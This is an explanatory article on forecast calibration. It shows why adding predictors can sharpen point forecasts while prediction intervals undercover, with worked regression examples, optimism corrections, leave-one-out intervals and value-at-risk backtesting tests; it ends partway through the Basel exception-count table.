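# Why multivariate forecast models can sharpen point predictions yet still undercover their prediction intervals

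## Point accuracy, interval width and coverage

A forecast of a quantity such as next month's inflation or tomorrow's wind speed often has two parts. The point forecast is a single predicted value, usually the mean or median of a predicted distribution. The prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Good point forecasts do not guarantee good intervals. Multivariate models forecast a series using other series as well as its own past, and the extra series can bring the point forecasts closer to the outcomes even while the outcomes fall outside the intervals more often than the stated probability implies.

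Suppose a bakery wants to forecast its loaf sales for next Saturday. A simple model uses the bakery's own past sales. A multivariate model might add covariates, such as the temperature and the sales of a second branch. The point forecast might be 200 loaves, with a 95% prediction interval from 161 to 239. The interval's nominal coverage is 95%. After a hundred Saturdays, the baker can calculate the empirical coverage, which is the share of sales figures that fell inside their intervals. If 83 fell inside, the intervals undercover. If 99 did, they overcover, and the baker has been keeping more spare flour than necessary.

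Nominal and empirical coverage should match. More generally, a forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration matters because people act on the stated probabilities. *$t_0$* (2026), a paper on a pretrained forecasting model, gives the example of a buyer who stocks enough to meet the 0.9 quantile of demand, expecting to run short one time in ten. If the forecast quantile is too low, shortages happen more often than that.

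Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals. The baker can measure it on the day the forecasts come out because it does not depend on the sales, but can measure calibration only after the sales are known.

### Why point accuracy leaves the width open

The usual measure of point accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between outcome and point forecast. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes the squared error as $(x-y)^2$, where $x$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome, so the width of the prediction interval does not affect it. Absolute error and percentage error do not depend on the width either.

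Suppose two forecasters give the bakery identical point forecasts every week, but one attaches a standard deviation of 20 loaves and the other a standard deviation of 10. Their RMSEs are identical, because RMSE depends only on the point forecasts and the outcomes. But if the errors really have a standard deviation of 20, the first forecaster's 95% intervals (plus or minus 39 loaves) contain the outcome 95% of the time, and the second's (plus or minus about 20) only 67% of the time. A contest judged on RMSE therefore gives entrants no incentive to get the standard deviation right, and a multivariate model can win one whatever standard deviation it reports.

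### From stated spread to coverage

How much coverage a wrong standard deviation costs follows from a short calculation. Let the point forecast be $m$, the outcome $y$, and the error $e = y - m$. Assume that the errors are normal and unbiased, with actual standard deviation $\sigma$. Because the errors average zero, $\sigma$ is also the RMSE. The model's stated standard deviation is $s$, which may differ from $\sigma$. The nominal 95% interval is $m \pm 1.96s$, and it contains the outcome when

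$$|e| \le 1.96\,s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \left|\frac{e}{\sigma}\right| \le 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sigma}.$$

The quantity $e/\sigma$ is a standard normal variable. Write $r = s/\sigma$ for the spread-error ratio, the stated standard deviation divided by the actual RMSE, and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function. Then

$$\text{coverage} = 2\,\Phi(1.96\,r) - 1.$$

For an 80% interval, 1.28 replaces 1.96. The size of the errors does not appear in the formula, so a model with an RMSE of 2 loaves and a model with an RMSE of 200 loaves have the same coverage if they have the same $r$.

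| Spread-error ratio r | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Coverage of a nominal 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 48% |

A stated standard deviation that is 20% too small raises the share of misses from 5% to nearly 12%. In the table, lowering the ratio from 1.0 to 0.8 reduces coverage by seven points, while raising it to 1.2 adds only three. A model whose ratio is 0.8 on half its forecasts and 1.2 on the other half therefore covers about 93%, although its average ratio is 1.0.

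Measured ratios can be far from 1. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) examined 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead. Each came from a five-member ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same date whose spread represents the uncertainty. The average of the members had an RMSE of 3.30 millibars and the typical spread was 2.13 millibars, so $r$ is about 0.65 and the formula gives a coverage of about 79% for a nominal 95% interval. This figure is approximate because the spread varied from day to day.

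Bias lowers coverage too. If the point forecasts are too low by one standard deviation of the error, a 95% interval with the right width for unbiased forecasts covers only 83% of outcomes, the same as an unbiased interval that is 30% too narrow. With a bias of half a standard deviation, coverage is 92%. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), which compares ways of predicting a replication's result from the earlier literature, gives an example from its simulations. One model had the narrowest intervals in nearly all scenarios of one type but rarely the best coverage, and the paper notes that intervals have little value when the point forecasts are biased.

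The spread-error ratio picks up much of this, because bias raises the RMSE in its denominator. It is less reliable for choosing a correction. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) identifies ensembles whose spread is smaller than their error but that need even less spread to become calibrated. This happens when the long-run variability of the forecasts differs from that of the outcomes. However, when the point forecasts are held fixed, as in the formula above, a wider interval always covers more.

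Average coverage can also look right when the intervals are wrong. Suppose the bakery opens five days a week and its model has a ratio of 0.8 on Saturdays and 1.09 on the other four days. Overall coverage is 95%, but coverage on Saturdays, when running out costs the most, is 88%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in multi-step forecasts, where intervals too narrow at one forecast distance and too wide at another average out when pooled. An interval can also reach its nominal coverage with both ends shifted in the same direction, which is why *$t_0$* reports coverage at each quantile as well as for the whole band. Formal tests can judge whether a shortfall is larger than chance would produce, but a test of pooled coverage can miss the same errors.

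### Sharpness subject to calibration

Coverage is easy to achieve on its own. A baker can ignore the season, the weather and last week's sales, quote the range that held 95% of all past sales every day, and still get close to 95% coverage as long as demand stays stable. But the interval will be very wide and of little use. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the narrowest forecasts among those whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

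They illustrated the point with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changed from one forecast to the next. An ideal forecaster knew the current mean. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2. The two forecasters' 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, so coverage could not distinguish them. But the ideal forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster's.

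This is also the best case for a multivariate model. A good covariate supplies knowledge of the current mean, which here narrows the interval by 29% without reducing coverage. Better information should narrow intervals, and narrowing is a fault only when it exceeds what the information justifies. If the ideal forecaster had halved its stated variance again, to 0.5, its point forecasts would have been just as accurate, but its nominal 90% intervals would have covered about 75% of outcomes.

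Weighing width against misses takes a single number, and the interval score provides one. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the interval}).$$

The distance is zero when the interval contains the outcome, and lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery, who wrote the score with a minus sign so that higher was better, traced it to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so each loaf by which sales miss the interval adds as much to the score as 40 loaves of extra width. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles they actually believe.

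Gneiting and Raftery compared three interval forecasting methods on a simulated series whose volatility depends on its latest value, with 100,000 forecasts from each method. All three covered 95% of the outcomes to within 0.1 percentage points. The narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for intervals built from the true quantiles. They were narrower on average because they shrank to a single point when volatility was highest, which is when they needed to be widest. Their interval score was therefore worse, at 10.64 against 9.55 for the true quantiles (lower is better). The third method ignored the current state of the series and scored 16.09.

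By the same score, an overconfident multivariate model can give the bakery worse intervals than a less accurate model. Suppose the model built on past sales has an RMSE of 20 loaves and a stated standard deviation of 20. Adding covariates cuts the RMSE to 18, but the stated standard deviation drops to 12.6, so $r$ is 0.7 and coverage is 83%. With normal errors, the average interval score is about 94 for the old model and 106 for the new one. If the new model's stated standard deviation had been 18, it would have scored 84, beating the old model on both RMSE and interval score.

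### Smaller errors, still smaller stated errors

In real forecasts, the pattern ranges from mild to severe. Gneiting and colleagues compared methods for predicting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the Oregon-Washington border, over 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. An autoregressive model used measurements from the site. A second method added readings from two nearby meteorological towers and fitted a separate model to each weather regime.

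| | Site data only | With nearby towers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (m/s) | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Average width of 90% interval (m/s) | 6.55 | 5.31 |
| Coverage of 90% interval | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Coverage of 50% interval | 55.6% | 51.2% |

The second method reduced the error by 12% and the width of the 90% interval by 19%, but the interval's coverage fell below 90%. Few wind farm operators would object to that tradeoff. The 50% intervals had been too wide, and their coverage moved closer to 50%. The second method also scored better on the whole predicted distribution. The two methods differed in more than the extra tower data, so that data alone cannot explain these changes.

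*Morpheus-2.0* (Aakriti, Cherukumalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap for a pretrained model that reads targets and covariates together. Across the 97 forecasting tasks of a public benchmark, its point error relative to a simple seasonal forecast is 0.685, slightly better than the 0.698 of Chronos-2, another pretrained multivariate model. Its nominal 80% intervals contain 49.3% of the outcomes. Solving the coverage formula for the spread-error ratio gives about 0.52, and the model's 60% intervals, which cover 34.3%, give almost the same value. These estimates are rough because the coverage figures average over very different series, but their agreement fits the paper's diagnosis that the defect is "one of width rather than location". A larger version, which pools the predicted distributions of five such models, raises the coverage of the 80% intervals to 75.7% and cuts the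 point error to 0.646, so better coverage did not reduce accuracy here.

Accurate pretrained models do not always undercover. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five pretrained models with two baselines. It found that the pretrained models were consistently better calibrated, with no systematic overconfidence or underconfidence.

If a new covariate cuts both the actual error and the stated error by 10%, $r$ and coverage stay the same. A model that was calibrated before will therefore undercover only if its stated error falls by a larger fraction than its actual error. In the bakery example, the RMSE fell by 10% and the stated standard deviation by 37%. It remains to explain why the stated error can fall further, since both numbers come from the same model and usually from the same data.

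## A regression with many predictors, worked by hand

The stated error can fall further than the actual error because fitting a model absorbs some of the noise in the data. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, picks the coefficients that minimize the squared errors on the fitting data, so these in-sample errors are smaller than the errors the same coefficients make out of sample, on new data. A forecaster who bases intervals on the in-sample spread will make them too narrow, and each added predictor makes them narrower still relative to the real errors.

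### Two models and 80 observations

Suppose a forecaster has $n = 80$ observations of a target and its possible predictors. All the variables are jointly normal with mean zero, so a linear regression without an intercept is a correct model for any subset of the predictors. Let $p$ be the number of predictors in the model and $v$ the noise variance, the variance of the target that would remain if the forecaster knew the best coefficients. Model A has two predictors and a noise variance of 1. Model B adds 22 more predictors, which lowers the noise variance to 0.6.

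The forecaster fits both models by least squares and takes the average squared in-sample error as the error variance. Averaged over many samples, the two error variances are

$$\text{in-sample} = v\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right), \qquad \text{out-of-sample} = v\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

For model B, the in-sample variance is 0.6 × 56/80 = 0.42 and the out-of-sample variance is 0.6 × 79/55 = 0.862. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.648 and 0.928. Substituting these into the coverage formula from the previous section gives the coverage of model B's prediction intervals.

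| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 2 | 24 |
| Noise variance | 1 | 0.6 |
| RMSE on new data | 1.013 | 0.928 |
| Stated standard deviation | 0.987 | 0.648 |
| Spread-error ratio | 0.975 | 0.698 |
| Width of nominal 95% interval | 3.87 | 2.54 |
| Coverage | 94% | 83% |
| Interval score (lower is better) | 4.74 | 5.46 |

Model B's RMSE is 8% lower than model A's, but its intervals are 34% narrower, miss three times as often and have a worse interval score. If model B's intervals used its true error standard deviation of 0.928, they would have a width of 3.64, cover 95% of outcomes and score 4.34. The extra predictors therefore justify intervals 8% narrower than correct intervals for model A, and the rest of the narrowing is an error.

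These figures use normal approximations. They fix the stated variance at its average, although it varies from sample to sample, and don't account for forecasts being less accurate when the predictors take unusual values. Allowing for both lowers each model's coverage by about half a percentage point, to roughly 94.0% and 82.4%.

The noise variance cancels out of the spread-error ratio:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(n-p)(n-p-1)}{n(n-1)}} \approx 1 - \frac{p}{n}.$$

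So coverage depends only on how many predictors the model has per observation. One predictor for every ten observations gives a ratio of about 0.9 and a coverage of about 92%, and one for every five gives about 88%. Better predictors would lower the RMSE without changing the coverage. Model B would have a lower RMSE than model A at any noise variance below 0.71, but its coverage would still be 83%. Without any correction, its interval score would be better than model A's only at a noise variance below about 0.45. Between those two values, adding the 22 predictors improves the point forecasts but worsens the interval score.

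### Where the gap comes from

The in-sample formula follows from counting dimensions. The 80 in-sample errors must be uncorrelated with each of the $p$ predictors, because otherwise changing the coefficients would reduce the sum of squared errors. The errors can therefore vary in only $n-p$ directions, and each direction adds $v$ to the expected sum of squares. Dividing the total, $(n-p)v$, by $n$ gives $v(1-p/n)$. With 24 coefficients and 80 observations, the in-sample mean squared error is on average 30% below the noise variance.

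The out-of-sample error is the sum of the noise in the new outcome and the error from estimating the coefficients, which is the difference between the best and the estimated coefficients multiplied by the new predictor values. The two are independent, so their variances add. If $X$ is the table of 80 observations on the $p$ predictors, the estimated coefficients have covariance $v(X'X)^{-1}$. For normal predictors with covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $(X'X)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$. Averaging over new predictor values then gives the estimation error a variance of $vp/(n-p-1)$, and adding the noise variance $v$ gives the out-of-sample formula.

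Statisticians call the gap between test error and training error optimism. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, split it into parts that show what happens to model B:

| | Amount added | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample error | | 0.420 |
| Noise that the fit absorbed | 0.180 | 0.600 |
| Coefficient error, at the old predictor values | 0.180 | 0.780 |
| Further coefficient error, at new predictor values | 0.082 | 0.862 |

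The two equal steps both arise because the coefficients partly fit the noise in the 80 observations. This reduces the in-sample error by $vp/n$. The next 80 outcomes have different noise, so fitting the old noise adds $vp/n$ to the error there. The last step arises because new predictor values can fall where the old data gave imprecise estimates of the coefficients. Older formulas for optimism often omit this step because they assume that the new predictor values are the same as the old ones.

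Rosset and Tibshirani proved that for least squares the last step is never negative. In their simulations with 100 observations and 50 predictors, the formula closely matched the error for normal and uniform predictors, but considerably understated it for predictors with heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values. Many financial series have heavy tails, so a model like B would probably do worse on them than the table suggests. A linear model that misses a curved relationship has a further source of error on new data. Heavy penalties on large coefficients reduce the last step, and in ridge regression, which uses such a penalty, it can even be negative.

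In the extreme case, a model has as many coefficients as observations. It fits every point exactly, so the in-sample error is zero and an interval built from that error has zero width. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) describes optimism as reaching its maximum in this case.

### Repairing model B

The simplest fix is the degrees-of-freedom correction, which divides the sum of squared errors by $n-p$ instead of $n$. This makes the estimated noise variance correct on average, at 0.6. Model B's stated standard deviation rises to 0.775, its spread-error ratio to 0.83 and its coverage to about 90%. Its interval score improves to 4.62, which is already better than model A's.

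The intervals are still too narrow because 0.6 is the noise variance, while the forecast error also includes coefficient error. For a forecast at predictor values $x_0$, the full variance is

$$\hat v\left(1 + x_0'(X'X)^{-1}x_0\right),$$

where $\hat v$ is the corrected estimate of the noise variance. The second term in the bracket averages 24/55, or 0.44, for model B. It is smaller when the predictors are near their usual values and larger when they are not, so the interval's width now depends on the forecast. Coverage rises to about 94.5%.

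The last half point comes from the multiplier. Because the forecaster estimated the noise variance from 56 degrees of freedom, the standardised error follows a t distribution, and a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.003 instead of 1.96. With normal noise, the resulting interval covers exactly 95%.

| Stated variance | Average value | Multiplier | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares divided by $n$ | 0.420 | 1.96 | 83% |
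| Sum of squares divided by $n-p$ | 0.600 | 1.96 | 90% |
| The same, plus coefficient uncertainty | 0.862 | 1.96 | 94.5% |
| The same, with the t quantile | 0.862 | 2.003 | 95% |

The first two corrections each widen model B's intervals by about 20%, so a forecaster who makes only the first gets about half of their combined widening. Together they widen model A's intervals by less than 3%, and a forecaster used to small models could easily leave them out without noticing.

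Rosset and Tibshirani give a shortcut for estimating the average out-of-sample variance, which is to multiply the sum of squared in-sample errors by $(n-1)/((n-p)(n-p-1))$. They trace this correction to Tukey's work in 1967. For model B, the result is 2.05 times the uncorrected variance. The shortcut gives the same variance for every forecast, so it cannot widen the interval when the predictors are unusual.

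### Counting the regressors in a vector autoregression

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a linear model in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Each equation has one regressor for each lag of each variable, usually plus an intercept. A model of six quarterly series with four lags has 24 regressors per equation. Fitted to 20 years of data, each equation is the size of model B.

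The next table applies the formulas above to VARs with four lags and 80 quarters of data, without intercepts. Coverage is for nominal 95% intervals built from the uncorrected in-sample variance, which divides by $n$, as maximum likelihood does. The last column shows how far the noise variance must fall, relative to the one-variable model, for the larger model to have the lower RMSE.

| Variables | Regressors per equation | Coverage without correction | Noise variance needed for a lower RMSE |
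|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 94% | |
| 3 | 12 | 90% | below 0.89 |
| 6 | 24 | 83% | below 0.73 |
| 10 | 40 | 67% | below 0.52 |

A ten-variable VAR that halved the noise variance would therefore have slightly better point forecasts than the one-variable model, but a third of outcomes would fall outside its 95% intervals.

The table is a rough guide. The regressors in a VAR are past values of the series, not independent draws, so the formulas hold only approximately. For forecasts several quarters ahead, the forecaster feeds earlier forecasts back into the equations, so coefficient error enters more than once. Shrinkage methods, which pull coefficients towards zero or another default, reduce the effective number of regressors. For the lasso, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero, Rosset and Tibshirani report that with normal noise the optimism at the old predictor values depends on the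 expected number of nonzero coefficients.

### Estimating the ends of the interval directly

A forecaster can avoid estimating the error variance by estimating the ends of the interval directly, as quantile regression does. For the 0.9 quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which an outcome lies above the fitted line and 0.1 for each unit below, so the best line has about 90% of the observations beneath it. But the line was fitted to those same observations, so 90% is again an optimistic estimate of the share of new outcomes that will fall below it.

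Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out the size of the effect. They assumed a correct linear model with normal predictors and noise of almost any smooth distribution, and let $n$ and $p$ grow together with a fixed, small ratio $p/n$. Writing $\alpha$ for the quantile level, which must be above one half, they proved that the share of new outcomes below the estimated quantile approaches

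$$\alpha - \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{p}{n}$$

plus terms that are negligible when $p/n$ is small. With ten observations per predictor, the estimated 0.9 quantile has about 86% of new outcomes beneath it. More data do not help if the number of predictors grows in proportion. Classical theory missed this because it held $p$ fixed while $n$ grew, and the shortfall then vanishes.

A least-squares forecaster who used the uncorrected in-sample variance and a normal quantile would do a little better in the same situation, with about 88% of outcomes below the stated 0.9 quantile. Simulations in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) agree with the formula even when the ratio of predictors to observations is fairly large. With 300 observations and 90 predictors, more than 20% of outcomes exceeded the estimated 0.9 quantile, when 10% should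 have and the formula gives 22%. The bias was already visible with 15 predictors.

#### Coefficient error and intercept error

Errors in the coefficients tilt the estimated line, so it is too high for some predictor values and too low for others. Suppose the noise is standard normal, so the true 0.9 quantile is 1.28 above the mean. If the line is 0.5 too high for half of the forecasts, 96.3% of those outcomes fall below it, 6.3 points more than intended. If it is 0.5 too low for the other half, only 78.3% do, 11.7 points fewer than intended. On average, 87.3% of outcomes fall below the line instead of 90%. The shortfall is larger than the excess because outcomes are rarer further from the centre of the distribution, so lowering the line by 0.5 excludes more outcomes than raising it by 0.5 adds.

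Bai and colleagues proved that any sufficiently small coefficient error lowers coverage in this way, whichever method produced it. Their proof covers quantile levels above 0.75, predictors with a symmetric distribution, normal or not, and noise with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. The lost coverage is at least proportional to the square of the coefficient error's size.

The intercept moves the whole line up or down, so its error can lower or raise coverage. With normal noise, the estimated intercept is slightly too low, which lowers coverage. Bai and colleagues also showed that, at any quantile level, the intercept comes out too high for some noise distributions, namely those whose density drops steeply enough at the quantile. For normal noise, a 0.9 quantile and $p/n = 0.1$, their formulas imply that the intercept accounts for about 0.7 points of the 4-point shortfall and the coefficients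 for about 3.3.

The final formula does not depend on the noise distribution because two terms cancel. To first order, the coefficients' contribution to coverage is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\phi'}{2\phi^2}\cdot\frac{p}{n},$$

where $\phi$ is the noise density at the quantile and $\phi'$ its slope. The slope is negative in the tail of a single-peaked distribution, so this is a loss. The intercept's contribution has the same term with the opposite sign, together with $-(\alpha-\tfrac12)p/n$. Adding the two contributions leaves only the last piece. A steeper density makes coefficient error more costly and raises the intercept by enough to compensate.

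#### Simulated and real data

In simulations with 100 predictors and normal noise, Bai and colleagues found that the coverage of quantile regression closely matched their full theory for $p/n$ from 0.02 to 0.5. The short formula above was accurate over almost all of that range for the 0.8 quantile, and at small $p/n$ for the 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles.

They then estimated 0.9 quantiles on six public data sets, using a linear model and neural networks with two hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of test outcomes that fell below the estimated quantile, averaged over eight runs. This percentage should be 90.

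| Data | Predictors | Training observations | Linear | Network, width 64 | Network, width 512 | Width 512, only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bike sharing | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Tennessee school study | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical expenditure, panel 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
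| Medical expenditure, panel 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
| Medical expenditure, panel 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The linear models covered close to 90% because they had many observations per predictor. The crime data had the fewest, about 16, and the largest shortfall. The neural networks covered much less, and in every row the fully trained wide network covered less than the narrow one. Training only the last layer of the wide network brought coverage back to between 88% and 90%. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, but optimism would produce this ordering, because the more freely a model can fit its training data, the more its training errors understate its errors on new data.

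To isolate the effect of the ratio, Bai and colleagues reduced the number of training observations in the second medical panel. The linear model's coverage fell from 89.8% at a ratio of 0.01 to 87.2% at 0.2. They repeated the test with artificial outcomes generated from a fitted linear model plus normal noise, so that the linear model was correct, and coverage at 0.2 was 87.0%. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship therefore did not cause the shortfall. The formula gives 82% at that ratio, a shortfall more than twice as large as the real one. The difference may arise because the survey's predictors are not normal, or because some are redundant, which would lower the effective ratio. The experiment does not show which of these matters.

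Bai and colleagues proved that when a model has many more coefficients than observations and the noise is symmetric, gradient descent on the quantile objective ends at a line through every training point, whatever the quantile level, and that about 50% of new outcomes fall below it. The upper and lower ends of an interval would then be the same line.

#### Aiming for a higher quantile

The formula suggests correcting the undercoverage by estimating a higher quantile than the one needed. At $p/n = 0.1$, estimating the 0.944 quantile gives about 90% coverage. Gibbs and colleagues tested a version of this correction that does not depend on the linear model. It chooses the level by leave-one-out cross-validation, refitting the model without each observation in turn and checking whether that observation falls below the refitted line. In their simulations this worked up to a $p/n$ of about 0.1.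 Beyond that, every level undercovered, even those close to 1, because the coefficient error was too large to offset by changing the level. They restored coverage by adding a ridge penalty and choosing the penalty and the level together. They also found a way to compute all the leave-one-out results from a single fit, which avoids most of the computation.

### Intervals from leave-one-out residuals

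Leave-one-out errors can also replace the variance estimate in an ordinary regression. Steinberger and Leeb (2016), in *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Remove one observation, fit the model to the rest, and record the error in predicting the removed observation.
2. Repeat for every observation, which gives $n$ leave-one-out residuals.
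3. Fit the model to all the data and make the point forecast.
4. For a 95% interval, add the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the residuals to the point forecast.

Each residual comes from an observation left out of the fit used to predict it, so it behaves almost like an error on new data. The only difference is that the fit uses one fewer observation. The interval does not assume normal noise and can be lopsided if the errors are.

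With least squares, leave-one-out residuals can be computed without refitting the model 80 times. Each one equals the ordinary residual divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is the observation's leverage, a measure of how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. Leverages always average $p/n$, which is 0.3 in model B, so the division enlarges a typical residual by about 43%. Multiplying the in-sample standard deviation of 0.648 by 1.43 gives about 0.93, almost exactly the RMSE on new data. The division replaces both the degrees-of-freedom correction and the allowance for coefficient uncertainty.

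#### When the method works

Steinberger and Leeb proved that coverage approaches the nominal level even when the number of predictors is a fixed fraction of the number of observations. Their guarantee holds for the forecaster's particular sample, not only on average over samples, which matters to someone who fits a model once and uses it for many forecasts.

The proof assumes a linear model and independent observations. The estimator must treat all observations alike, and removing any one must barely change the coefficients. The overall coefficient error may be large but must settle at a constant level as the data grow. Either the predictors must be normally distributed or the error must be spread over many coefficients. Least squares meets these conditions when $p/n$ stays below 1 and the noise has a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails.

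Steinberger and Leeb later dropped the linear model in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms* (2018). They mainly require that the forecasts are stable when one observation is removed and that their errors stay bounded. The noise must also be independent of the predictors. The model need not converge to the true relationship, which is generally impossible with many predictors. They note that the same interval built from ordinary residuals would generally fail in this setting.

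A simpler way to get errors on unseen data is to fit the model on half the sample and measure its errors on the other half. This gives valid coverage, but the model has fewer observations to learn from. Steinberger and Leeb calculated the effect on interval length for large samples in an example where the noise is either −1 or 1 with equal probability and $p/n$ is 0.4. The leave-one-out 95% interval is about 4.7 long. Splitting the sample doubles $p/n$ to 0.8 and lengthens the interval to about 9.

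Steinberger and Leeb showed that for noise distributions such as the normal, leave-one-out intervals are also shorter for more accurate models. A forecaster comparing models A and B this way would therefore tend to find model B's intervals about 8% shorter, in line with its lower RMSE.

The guarantee is for large samples, and 80 observations is not many. The 95% interval runs from the second-smallest leave-one-out residual to the 78th, so each end depends on a few extreme values. Even if the residuals were independent, the average coverage would be 76/81, or about 94%. The basic interval also has the same width for every forecast, so if the noise varies with the predictors, it will be too wide in some conditions and too narrow in others. To avoid this, Steinberger and Leeb suggest first dividing the residuals by an estimate of the local standard deviation.

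Time series violate the assumption of independent observations. Predicting one month from all the others uses later data, which a real forecaster would not have had, and neighbouring months can carry much of the same information. The nearest equivalent for time series is to refit the model at each past date on the data available then and collect the errors of its forecasts.

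## Testing coverage: daily bank risk forecasts

Refitting a model at each past date produces a series of prediction intervals to compare with the outcomes that followed. If only 90% of outcomes fall inside nominal 95% intervals, the model may be faulty or the shortfall may be due to chance. In the 1990s economists developed tests to distinguish these explanations, mostly for forecasts of how much a bank might lose on its trading portfolio by the next day.

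Banks state their daily risk forecast as value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1% or 5%. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives the example of a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million, which means the bank should lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011) point out in *Testing interval forecasts* that a VaR is a one-sided prediction interval. A 1% VaR has a nominal coverage of 99%, and the interval has no upper limit because an unexpectedly large profit does the bank no harm.

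Each day is a hit if the outcome falls inside the interval and a miss if it falls outside. Finance writers call a miss a violation, an exceedance or an exception, and many call it a "hit", the opposite of the usage here. If the stated probabilities are right, misses occur with the stated probability, and earlier misses don't help predict the next one. Separate tests check these two properties.

### Counting the misses

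Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, tested the frequency with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed count is under two assumptions. Let $T$ be the number of intervals, $x$ the number of misses, $p$ the stated probability of a miss and $\hat p = x/T$ the observed share. The statistic is

$$LR_{uc} = 2\left[x\ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + (T-x)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}\right].$$

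The test statistic is zero when observed coverage equals the stated coverage and grows as the two move apart. If the model is correct and the sample is large, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster issues 250 intervals with a nominal coverage of 95%, and 30 outcomes fall outside them, a miss rate of 12%. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the sum of 30 × ln(0.12/0.05), or 26.3, and 220 × ln(0.88/0.95), or −16.8. The result is about 18.9, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84, so the forecaster should conclude that the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

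Another forecaster has only 40 intervals, from ten years of quarterly forecasts, and 4 misses. Coverage is 90% and the statistic is about 1.7, so the test does not reject, although a true coverage of 90% would mean twice as many misses as intended. With 40 intervals, the test rejects for undercoverage only at 6 or more misses, where the statistic exceeds 3.84.

A test's power is how often it catches a faulty model. The table gives the chance that Kupiec's test rejects nominal 95% intervals for having too many misses, assuming the misses are independent. The spread-error ratios are the ones used in the coverage formula in the first section.

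| Spread-error ratio | True coverage | 40 intervals | 250 intervals | 1,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 9% | 48% | 94% |
| 0.84 | 90% | 21% | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 32% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

With only 40 outcomes, even the 24-predictor regression from the previous section, which covers 83%, would pass this test three times in ten, so a pass on a short record is weak evidence of calibration. The 3.84 threshold is also unreliable in samples this small. Forty intervals without a miss give a statistic of 4.1, so the test rejects them as too wide, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 13% chance of such a run.

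Tests have less power for a 1% VaR because misses are rarer. Campbell cites Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose losses exceed its reported 1% VaR on 3% of days. A test using one year of daily data detects the problem only 65% of the time, and one using two years about 90%. If profits are normally distributed, that bank holds about 20% too little capital. In Lopez's simulations in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (1999), the tests then available to regulators also often accepted inaccurate models.

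### The Basel exception count

Regulators use a simpler rule. A 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, the international agreement on bank capital, let large banks set aside capital for trading losses according to their own VaR models, and US banks began doing so in 1998. The amendment tied the amount to the models' record. Under the original rules, a bank counted the days among the last 250 on which its loss exceeded the one-day 1% VaR, and the count put the model in a zone:

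| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier on average VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Rises with each exception |
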